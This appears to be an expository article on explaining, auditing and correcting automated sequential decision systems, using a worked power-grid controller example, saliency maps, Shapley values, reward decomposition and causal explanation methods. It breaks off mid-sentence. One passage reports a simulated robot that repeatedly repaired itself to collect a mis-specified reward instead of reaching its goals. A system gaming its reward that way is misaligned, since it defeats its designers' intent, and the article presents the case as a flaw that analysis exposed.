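# Explanation, audit and human correction of automated sequential decision systems

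## Sequential decisions and how they differ from predictions

A sequential decision system chooses one action after another, and each action affects the situations it encounters later. Examples include industrial controllers, robots, software that adjusts a patient's treatment from week to week, and language-model agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. People who run such a system or are affected by it may want to know why it acted as it did, check how it behaves over a year, dispute an outcome, or change what it will do next. Research on how to help them draws on machine learning, robotics, control theory and law.

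Sequential decision systems are usually contrasted with predictive systems, which output a label or a score for one case at a time without planning later steps. A credit model, for example, takes one applicant's financial records, outputs a probability of default, and goes on to the next applicant. A power grid controller's actions, by contrast, change the conditions for its later decisions. If it cuts off a district at three in the afternoon, the batteries will have more charge left at six than they otherwise would, and whether the cut was sensible depends on conditions that evening.

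Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, define sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal or a total reward, where earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states may influence each choice. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, call methods that treat each decision independently "myopic" and argue that they cannot adequately solve problems such as autonomous driving, wildfire fighting or managing a power grid.

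### A blurred boundary

A single decision is formally a sequence of length one, so every predictive system is a sequential system with only one step. Baier and colleagues accept this and add that any single decision can also be described as one action in a larger sequential problem. A language model can easily change from making single decisions to making sequential ones. In the older style of training on human preferences, a model receives one prompt, emits one response, and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision problem with a horizon of one step. A model given a search tool and a task that takes fifty calls acts over many steps in a world it only partly observes.

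Predictions can also change the world without any planning, because when people act on a prediction, it may influence the outcome it was about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *Performative Prediction*. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give everyday examples in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A bank charges a higher interest rate to customers with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A navigation app recommends the fastest road out of a concert, and the road jams. Some US school districts predict which pupils may not graduate, then spend money to help them graduate, which makes the predictions false if it succeeds.

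A system counts as sequential only if its own calculation includes the consequences of its decisions. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that performative prediction is an unusual special case of the standard sequential model. The "action" is the release of a whole model, not a decision about one person, and in the basic version the world's response to each new model doesn't depend on earlier ones. A bank that retrains its credit model every year therefore faces something like a sequential problem, even though its model is a plain classifier. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls this sort of arrangement "human-driven RL", with the company's engineers supplying the feedback loop that the software lacks.

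Researchers can also include the feedback loop in the model itself. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats people's features as changing over time in response to the decisions made about them, so that a decision-maker can account for how its choices change the population. This is useful in practice because fairness may require less of a trade-off in some of those future states than it does today.

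### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has four parts:

- a set of states $S$, each of which describes a situation the system can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number for the immediate benefit of taking action $a$ in state $s$, negative where the action does harm.

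A Markov decision process (MDP) is named after the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can always include the relevant history in the state, though the number of states then grows. If the system cannot observe the full state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the system has to act on a belief about which state it is in. Control engineers describe the same set-up as a controller and a plant. They minimise costs where computer scientists maximise rewards, but the two problems are equivalent once the sign is changed.

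One run through an MDP produces a trajectory, a record of states, actions and rewards. The total that counts is the return, the sum of rewards from time $t$ onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At $\gamma = 0$, the system considers only the immediate reward. At $\gamma = 1$, it weighs all times equally, which is allowed if the problem ends after a known number of steps. In a problem without an end, a discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite. The mathematics does not determine the right value of $\gamma$, so the designer chooses it and thereby decides how far ahead consequences count.

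A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. (Some policies assign probabilities over actions, which changes little here.) The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s')$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. This equation is useful because it replaces a sum of rewards over a long future with a relation between one step and the next.

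The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It is the more important quantity for anyone who wants an explanation, since it puts a number on the options the system did not take. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

and the optimal policy picks the action with the highest one:

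$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q^*(s,a)$$

Nashed and colleagues misprint this last formula as $\arg\max_a V^*(s)$. Since $V^*(s)$ does not depend on $a$, every action would maximise it, and the formula would not identify a best action. The correct version, which Murphy also gives, uses $Q^*$.

### A controller that can cut power

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the model with a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The plant can raise or lower its price, and it can switch off any combination of neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. A much smaller version, with invented numbers, is simple enough to calculate by hand.

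On a hot afternoon, demand exceeds what the plant can generate, and the battery is full. The controller can cut neighbourhood A, cut neighbourhood B, or drain the battery to keep both supplied. Cutting a neighbourhood causes it a loss of 4. Draining the battery causes no immediate loss. In the evening, demand surges with probability 0.3. A surge causes a loss of 10 in each neighbourhood if the battery is empty, and no loss if it is full. There are only two steps, so $\gamma = 1$.

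| Action | Cost now | Expected evening cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A | 4, borne by A | 0 | 4 |
| Cut B | 4, borne by B | 0 | 4 |
| Drain the battery | 0 | 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6 | 6 |

Expressed as rewards, the action values are −4, −4 and −6, so the optimal policy cuts power to a neighbourhood. A system that looks only one step ahead compares immediate losses of 4, 4 and 0, so it drains the battery and will look like the better system on seven evenings in ten.

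The answer depends on the surge probability and the discount factor, which somebody had to estimate or choose. Draining has an expected loss of $20p$ when the surge probability is $p$, so the controller should drain if $p$ is below 0.2. It should also drain if the designer discounts the evening by a factor $\gamma$ below two thirds, because then $6\gamma$ is less than 4. A resident who objects to the cut might reasonably object to either number.

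Cutting A and cutting B have the same action value. An MDP can have several optimal policies, and Murphy notes that they must all share the same values, so the values give no basis for choosing between them. Software breaks the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as taking the last option in a list. Suppose the rule here is fixed and picks B. B is then cut on every afternoon like this one. After ten such afternoons, B has received a total penalty of 40 and A has received none, even though every decision was optimal.

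The optimal policy lowers the total expected cost but leaves neighbourhood B worse off. Under the myopic system, which drains the battery, each neighbourhood has an expected cost of 3. Under the optimal policy with its fixed tie-break, A's expected cost is 0 and B's is 4. The total falls only because A gains more than B loses. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would give each neighbourhood an expected cost of 2, which is better for both than draining the battery.

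Nashed and colleagues raise both problems in general terms. A reward function converts all good and bad outcomes into one unit, so the optimisation trades them off without distinguishing who is affected. And if the state leaves out an ethically important detail, the policy cannot distinguish between actions that are about equal for the task but very different for people. They suggest adding to the state whether a neighbourhood has backup generators, so that the penalty for an outage there can be lower. That would break the tie on a ground people could at least debate. The state could also include past cuts. By the Markov property, the controller's choice cannot depend on B's power loss last week unless the state records it, and recording it would have no effect until the reward also depended on it.

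### Planning and reinforcement learning

The two main ways to find a good policy are planning and reinforcement learning. Planning can compute a policy directly if the transition and reward functions are available. If they are not, reinforcement learning estimates one from rewards experienced in the world or in a simulator.

Value iteration is a simple planning method that starts with a guess, such as a value of 0 for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the optimal policy. In the power example, the first sweep through the states gives draining a value of 0 and cutting a value of −4, which is the myopic answer. It also gives an evening with a surge and an empty battery a value of −20. The second sweep uses that −20 to update the afternoon values, which lowers draining to −6, and the method is then finished.

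Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, has no transition function to consult. It keeps a table of estimated action values and, after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, moves one entry a little:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Murphy works through a small grid world with a reward at one end, in which the good news travels back only one square per episode. Bad news travels the same way here. If all estimates start at 0, the first surge on an empty battery teaches the learner that such evenings are bad, but the estimate for draining in the afternoon does not move until a second surge. Over five afternoons on which the learner drains the battery, the chance of at most one surge is about 53 percent. More often than not, then, it would come out of those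 five afternoons still rating the drain as free. The people of A and B would pay for its education, which is one reason why researchers prefer to train in simulators. Nashed and colleagues caution that many failures, especially ethical ones, may not show up there.

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) makes the distinction more precise. A planner can query its model about any state, in any order and as often as needed, while a reinforcement learner usually has to continue from the state its last action led to. The paper also separates methods by what they store. Planners tend to compute a temporary solution for the states near the current one, while learners store a solution for all states. The two criteria sometimes conflict. Value iteration and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, use a model but store a global solution,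 and the paper classifies them as "model-based reinforcement learning". The simpler usage, in which planning means computing from a given model, counts value iteration as planning and is enough for most purposes here.

The difference matters to someone who wants to question a decision. With a model, an analyst can rerun the hot afternoon, cutting A instead of B, and see what the model predicts. Without one, the analyst has the logs and the stored estimates, and somebody may have to build a simulator first. But a model represents only what its developers believed about the world. Nashed and colleagues call its faithfulness to real dynamics the most important and most fallible assumption in the field. If the true surge probability on such days is 0.1, a planner that uses 0.3 will cut power for no good reason, even though its calculations are correct.

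### Explanation, audit and correction

An explanation helps a person understand why a system acts as it does. Baier and colleagues sort what may need explaining into the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment as the system models it. A resident of B could ask about any of these. The answer to "Why did you cut anyone when the battery was full?" involves the evening surge, while the answer to "Why us and not A?" is a line of tie-breaking code that appears nowhere in the rewards or the probabilities. Feature attribution, a common tool for classifiers, scores how much each part of the input influenced an output. It would answer neither question well. For the controller, it might highlight the temperature and the battery level. Baier and colleagues observe that feature attribution may reveal which features drove an action without showing how the action serves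 the long-term objective.

An audit is an examination of the system's behaviour by someone other than its operator. It can succeed without any explanation. For example, a journalist with a list of outages could find that B always loses. But such totals give only a limited picture, because a policy prescribes an action for each situation. Nashed and colleagues therefore hold that analysing a policy means inspecting what it would do in every state. In their full version of the power plant, twenty neighbourhoods would give about two million possible actions in each state (two price moves times every combination of neighbourhoods to switch off). Gilbert and colleagues want auditors to examine the system's design as well, because they think the characteristic risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, including the horizon and the rewards. They propose "Reward Reports",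 living documents that record those choices so that third parties can audit them and people can contest them in court.

Correction means changing what the system does. An operator can override one action, edit the reward, add a constraint on the policy, or teach the system from feedback. An operator can do any of these without understanding the system, but the change may then cause new problems. Suppose an operator notices the outages in B and raises the penalty for cutting B from 4 to 5. The controller now cuts A every time. Replacing the fixed tie-break with a coin toss would have spread the outages across A and B without changing any action value. An accurate explanation does not correct anything by itself, and the residents of B may fully understand why they lose power and still keep losing it.

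Nashed and colleagues claimed in 2023 that researchers had done relatively little work on explaining sequential decisions compared with predictive systems, and had under-studied explanation and human involvement as ways to make sequential systems behave ethically. They said that human-in-the-loop methods, in which a person can approve, stop, replace or teach the system's actions, did exist for sequential systems, but that outside military research people had studied them "rarely if ever as problems with explicit ethical consequences".

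## Explaining why a system took one action

Residents of B want to know why the controller cut their power on one particular afternoon, and may have no interest in its policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), the study of how to make learned policies and their actions understandable to people. It sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a recorded sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. Some methods for explaining a single action measure which inputs influenced it. Others identify the expected consequences that made the action worth taking.

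Either sort of explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the action. "We cut B because B was using the most power" would satisfy many residents, but it would be false here, because B lost a tie. (The reasoning that language-model agents write out raises the same doubt.)

### Saliency maps

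Early work on explaining game-playing networks borrowed the saliency map from image classification. A saliency map is a feature attribution displayed as a heat map over the input, showing which regions most influence the output. For a network that plays Atari games, the input is a stack of recent screens and the output is a score for each possible action.

To make a map by perturbation, a researcher blurs one small patch of the screen, runs the network again and records how much the action scores change. Repeating this across the screen gives every patch a number, which sets its colour on the map. One variant, Jacobian saliency, uses calculus to estimate how the scores would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Another, object saliency, paints over an object, such as an enemy, with the background colour and measures the change in the action values. A third, attention saliency, relies on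 networks with a built-in mechanism for weighting parts of the screen.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out a technical problem with these edits. The game could never produce a half-blurred screen, so the network's response to one may not show how it responds to real screens.

Saliency maps, like other feature attributions, do not show what an action is for. Suppose one power controller cuts B to save charge for the evening, while a second was rewarded in training for keeping the battery full, because draining it wears it out. If both controllers would choose the same actions in every situation, a map computed from their choices would be identical for both. It would highlight the battery reading, and nobody could tell from it which purpose the cut served.

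### Testing what people read into the maps

Researchers nevertheless used the maps to support claims about what agents had learned. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to show where the agent was focusing, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. Some claims were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

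Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on Breakout and Amidar. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's internal state, so every altered screen was one the game could draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained networks open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. This suggests that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted region should move with the tunnel when the whole wall is shifted sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

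In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the network used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, including freezing it, replacing it with random numbers and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the salience of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in performance and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

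The third test concerned the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they came closer. Atrey and colleagues report no substantial correlation over 1,000 frames, although for one of the five enemies the correlation was −0.28 with a very small p-value, so it did become somewhat more salient at close range. But when the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on salience.

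These tests covered two games and one type of network, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses. The results contradicted the claim that the network "aims at tunnels", but they don't show that the maps were wrong. If a network has learned to use tunnels only on the right-hand side of the screen, its map should change when the tunnel moves, and a map that shows this change is faithful to the network. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. Later researchers tried to improve on the maps by defining more exactly what an attribution measures, or by explaining actions through their expected consequences.

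### Shapley values and three different questions

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players. For example, a parliament might have three parties, A and B with 49 seats each and C with 2, and require a majority to pass a law. Any two parties can pass a law together, but no party can do it alone. Each party's Shapley value is one third, so C has as much voting power as A or B.

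The calculation adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each makes on arrival. For a set of players $F$ and a function $v(C)$ that gives the result a group $C$ can achieve, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

In machine learning, the players are input features, and $v(C)$ is the model's output when only the features in $C$ are known. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the shares for a linear combination of games are the same linear combination of the shares for each game.

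In a sequential system it isn't obvious which output to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three candidates:

- the probability of the action the system takes, which they call behaviour;
- the return it actually achieves, which they call the outcome;
- an estimate of that return, made by the system or by an observer, which they call the prediction.

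For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the average probability of the action over all the states that share the known features, weighted by how often the system visits them. For the prediction, it is the average value estimate over the same states. For the outcome, it is the return the system would expect if it used only the known features to choose its action whenever it was in the state in question, and acted normally everywhere else.

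Their example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. The sign at the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and arrival earns 10. At the first junction both roads lead to the goal and are equally long, while a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The arrow and the distance receive equal shares in every case:

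| Share of each feature in | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return achieved | 0 | +2.5 |
| Estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The first sign influences where the car goes but not how well it does, because both roads are equally good. It also lowers the estimate, since a car at that sign still has further to travel. The power controller's choice between A and B is like the choice at the first junction, because something determines which neighbourhood loses power but does not affect the total.

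People who mix up these questions can draw badly wrong conclusions. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to a system's value function and treated the results as explanations of its behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by Beechey and colleagues, had already concluded that such explanations have no relation to an agent's behaviour or performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of zero, even when the agent is one move from defeat and has to block. When Beechey and colleagues attributed the outcome instead, the opponent's two threatening marks received the most credit.

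Whether these values are faithful depends on how the method fills in missing features. The car in the example follows the arrow and ignores the distance, but the distance still gets half the credit for the turn. On this route the two always go together, so anyone who knew the distance could predict the turn. The values therefore measure the information a feature carries about the action, even if the policy never uses that feature. An alternative version, which fills in each missing feature independently of the others, would give the arrow all the credit (0.5) and the distance none. But it has to run the policy on signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, which is the same problem as the half-blurred screen. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first version and say that users must understand which assumption the numbers rest on.

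Beechey and colleagues also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. In a Minesweeper example, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values, which suggested that seeing them made the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and checked it with a second calculation, much as Atrey and colleagues had recommended. In their 2023 paper, they had accidentally swapped the values for two coordinates in a taxi-driving example and still written an interpretation of them. Since even the people who designed the method could make sense of swapped values, a plausible interpretation is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

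Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate them. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Their largest version has at least 280 billion states and 36 features, which make about 69 billion subsets. Training on it converged after roughly as many updates as on somewhat smaller versions.

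At that size, nobody can compute the exact values for comparison. As Beechey and Şimşek point out, a low training error then means only that one network has learned to explain another's approximations. They show one position in which the recent guesses get the credit and the unused rows get none. This fits a sensible strategy, so the explanation is plausible, but its accuracy is unknown. The estimates can also become outdated while the system is still learning. When the explaining networks received only one or two updates per policy update, their errors rose sharply as the policy improved, while ten updates kept the errors fairly low.

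### Splitting the value of an action

Feature attributions, even good ones, describe the situation in which a system acted. Reward decomposition describes what the system stood to gain. It applies where the reward is a sum of parts with a meaning of their own, such as safety, speed and fuel, or the losses of different neighbourhoods. If $R=\sum_c R_c$, each part has its own action value:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=R_c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,Q_c^\pi(s',\pi(s')),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

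Every part must use the same policy $\pi$ for the later steps. If each part instead assumed the future that would be best for itself, the parts could add up to more than any real policy could achieve. To compare two actions, one subtracts part by part:

$$\Delta_c=Q_c^\pi(s,a)-Q_c^\pi(s,a')$$

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed the method for reinforcement learning in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

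For the power controller, the natural parts are the two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each loses 3 on average if the controller drains the battery, whereas if it cuts B, B loses 4 and A loses nothing. The controller prefers the cut because it leaves A better off by 3 and B worse off by 1, a net gain of 2. This explanation is more useful to the residents of B than a heat map over the battery gauge, because it shows that they are worse off for A's benefit.

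The same difference can be split by time, which gives a prediction of future rewards step by step. The cut costs 4 now and saves 6 in the evening. Both splits fit in one table:

| Effect of cutting B instead of draining | Now | Evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| On B | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| On both | −4 | +6 | +2 |

An operator who publishes only the bottom row can describe the cut as a small sacrifice that avoids a larger one. The right-hand column shows who makes the sacrifice. Both the row and the column are exact, so a faithful explanation can still mislead people if the operator chooses which parts to publish.

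*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method of looking ahead, by Khan and colleagues (2009), based on how often a policy is expected to reach states with extreme rewards. For the controller, the extreme state is an evening surge with an empty battery, which has a probability of 0.3 after draining and 0 after a cut.

Reward decomposition is faithful by construction if the system computes the parts and adds them up to choose. The guarantee is weaker if someone trains a second, decomposed model to explain an existing system, because the parts then come from the second model. The parts can also be wrong when the total is right. Suppose a learner estimates the expected losses from draining as 1 for A and 5 for B, when the true figures are 3 and 3. The total is still 6, and the controller still makes the right choice. But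 the explanation would be that the cut saves each neighbourhood 1, and the residents of B would wrongly conclude that it was good for them. To catch the error, someone would have to compare each neighbourhood's estimate with its actual losses.

Many rewards do not split into meaningful parts. If a game gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the reward can be separated only by time. Experiments with users are needed to determine how much decomposed rewards or saliency maps help people in practice.

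### "Why this and not that?"

The comparison above assumed that the residents wanted to know why the controller didn't drain the battery. People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative like this in mind. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues call the action taken the "fact" and the alternative the "foil", and an answer that compares them is a contrastive explanation. They divide automatic explanation into four steps: finding out which fact and foil the person means, finding the causes of the difference, selecting a few of those causes, and presenting them in words or pictures. They regard all four as open research problems.

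Changing the foil can change the answer completely. Cutting B has an advantage of 2 over draining the battery but ties with cutting A. If B's residents ask why A was not cut instead, and the explanation system wrongly assumes the foil is draining the battery, it will give them a correct account of the evening surge that does not answer their question.

A contrastive answer can also include the point at which the choice would flip, which for the controller is a surge probability of 0.2. Splitting the costs by neighbourhood reveals a second threshold. If the surge probability is $p$, cutting B instead of draining the battery saves A $10p$ and changes B's position by $10p-4$, which turns positive at 0.4:

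- Below 0.2, the controller drains the battery.
- Between 0.2 and 0.4, it cuts power, and if it cuts B then B would have been better off with draining.
- Above 0.4, B itself gains from being the neighbourhood that loses power.

The operator's estimated surge probability of 0.3 puts the controller in the middle range, so the residents of B now know to dispute that estimate. If it comes from three surges on ten similar afternoons, it is a weak basis for the decision, since a true probability of 0.15 would produce three or more surges in ten afternoons about 18 percent of the time.

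Finding such thresholds requires a model from which the scores can be recomputed. Baier and colleagues list contrastive explanation among the popular approaches in planning, where such a model is available. A system that learned its action values from experience stores no surge probability, so it can show that cutting scored −4 and draining −6, but not what would have reversed the order.

The foil's value also depends on what happens afterwards. $Q^\pi(s,a')$ is the value of taking the alternative action once and then returning to the usual policy. Someone who asks why the operator didn't drain the battery may be thinking of a different plan, such as draining it and then buying power from a neighbouring grid. Answering that question requires comparing whole action sequences.

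### Causes inside the decision model

Thresholds and differences describe one factor at a time, and an analyst still has to decide which factors are causes. Structural causal models offer a formal way to do this. A model has fixed background conditions, variables that could count as causes, and equations for how the variables affect each other. In a model of a house fire, for example, the oxygen in the air would normally be a background condition, so it couldn't count as the cause.

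*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) uses two models to apply this to MDPs. One represents how the features of the current state lead to an action under a fixed policy. The other represents how rewards, transition probabilities and state values lead to the policy, using the equations a planner would solve.

The definition of a cause used here comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a variable's value caused an action if a different value would have changed the action, perhaps only after some other variables had changed too. Those other changes must not be enough to change the action by themselves. A set of values that meets this definition is an "actual cause" if no smaller part of it does. Its responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that had to change.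 For a single value, responsibility is 1 if changing that value alone would change the action, and ½ if one other variable must change too.

The MeanRESP algorithm turns this into a score:

1. Choose a variable, or a set of variables, to test.
2. Leave everything else alone, try each alternative value, and record what share of the possible values would change the action.
3. If none would, change one other variable as well, then two, and so on. Discard any of these extra changes that alter the action by themselves.
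4. Average the shares over all the extra changes tried at that stage, and divide by one plus the number of other variables changed.

In the power example, the method can score possible causes of the controller's decision to cut B, but the scores depend on which alternative values the analyst considers possible. If the surge probability could be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, only one of the five values, 0.1, would change the action, so the surge probability scores 0.2. If the penalty for cutting B could be 2, 4, 6 or 8, two of the four values, 6 and 8, would make the controller cut A instead, so the penalty scores 0.5 and seems to be the more important cause. But if the penalty could be any even number from 2 to 20, its score would rise to 0.8, even though the controller is the same.

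The same thing happens in tests that Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues ran in 2022, in which a robot crosses a grid towards one of several goals and may break down on the way. They limited rewards to the range from −100 to 100. In one scenario the reward for the fourth goal was already at the maximum, and they give this as the reason it was not a cause of the robot's choice.

Other scenarios show the method at its best. One robot turned left instead of going directly to a goal worth 90. The highest-scoring cause was the time left before a breakdown (0.85), because the robot would have broken down on the direct route. In another scenario, the designers had given repairs a small positive reward, so the robot could keep collecting it by repairing itself repeatedly without going on to a goal. The causal analysis exposed this mistake because the rewards for goals the robot would never visit had no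 influence on its actions.

To see which explanations people prefer, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After the car took an action, such as changing lanes, each person ranked seven explanations for it. Four came from the causal method, and three came from older methods that use state features, rewards or transition probabilities without a formal definition of cause. All seven used the same sentence template.

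Three types of explanation had both an older and a causal version, and people preferred the causal version of each. One older explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision in the left lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People most preferred explanations based on features of the current state and causal explanations based on future states. They also preferred the older state-feature explanations to causal explanations based on rewards or probabilities. The study measured preference, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Participants could not inspect the policy, so they could not tell whether an explanation was true of it.

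The case for MeanRESP's faithfulness is a proof by Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, their causal model preserves the cause-and-effect relations in the planner's calculation. The exact method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of state features, so larger problems need sampling and other approximations. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes another causal system, which finds and ranks causes using alternative worlds sampled from a model that predicts the future. This system needs a good predictive model, but not a causal structure specified in advance.

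Even the exact method gives a faithful explanation only if the system chooses its actions through the computation that the method analyses. The statement "with a lower penalty it would have cut A" is true of a planner that recalculates its policy every day. But if a company trained a network last year and has not changed it since, lowering the penalty today would not change what the network does. The statement would then describe how training might have gone differently. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues note that rewards and transition probabilities do not appear explicitly in such networks, and give this as one reason why Shapley values cannot measure their influence.

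In the causal model's equation for choosing an action, the system takes any action whose value equals the highest available. Cutting A and cutting B have equal values, so the equation makes both "cut A" and "cut B" true, though the real controller cuts only B. A causal analysis can explain to the residents why the controller cut B rather than A only if the analyst includes the tie-breaking rule as a variable.

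## Explaining a whole policy or plan

Suppose the residents of B received a faithful explanation after each of ten hot afternoons. Each time, they would learn that cutting power beat draining the battery by 2 and that B had lost a tie with A. They might still conclude that they had been unlucky ten times, because none of the explanations covers how the controller breaks ties in general. They also wouldn't know what it does on a cold night or in the second week of a heat wave, because explanations of single actions cover only the situations that happened to arise.

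Describing a whole policy can be as unhelpful as pointing to the most relevant input. Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search*, imagine a chess program that tutors a student. The student probably wants to know what could happen next, which outcomes the program considered and how it compared them. Pointing to the upper left corner of the board as the most relevant input would not teach the student much about the suggested move, and a general account of how the program plays would be too abstract or too long.

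Researchers from planning, reinforcement learning, robotics and cognitive science met in September 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and divided what may need explaining into the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment. In the seminar report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues include the goals, history and human inputs behind the decisions in the sequence, and any mismatch between the system's model and the real world in the environment. One group at the seminar added that explanations vary in how many states and how long a period they cover. A saliency map covers one state at one moment, a policy covers every state, and a plan may cover only a few states but over a long period.

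### Showing selected moments

The simplest way to learn a policy is to watch it, but most of what a system does is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select the moments at which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

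For the hot afternoon, the best value is −4 and the worst is −6, so the importance is 2. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the trained system in a simulator and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Keep a short list of the most important states. When the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one if it scores higher.
3. Save the steps just before and after each chosen state, so that viewers can see the context.
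4. Wait a set number of steps before considering another state, so that the clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir tested their algorithm on a version of Pac-Man, running 50 simulations and keeping five clips of 40 states each. People who watched these clips were better at picking the stronger of two players than people who watched random clips. A second version of the algorithm avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already on the list.

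The amount of computation grows with the number of simulated steps, but the viewing time stays fixed. Five clips show 200 states whether the system can encounter a thousand states or a trillion. In a large problem, the usefulness of the clips therefore depends almost entirely on the importance score used to select them, and that score has several weaknesses.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that their importance measure, the difference in value between the best and worst actions, is sensitive to the number of actions. Suppose the controller serves twenty neighbourhoods and can cut any combination of them, with a penalty of 4 for each. On a quiet night, the best action is to cut nobody and the worst is to cut all twenty, so the importance is 80. On a hot afternoon when it has to cut one neighbourhood, the importance is only 76. The summary would fill up with quiet nights because the controller could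 have cut every neighbourhood needlessly.

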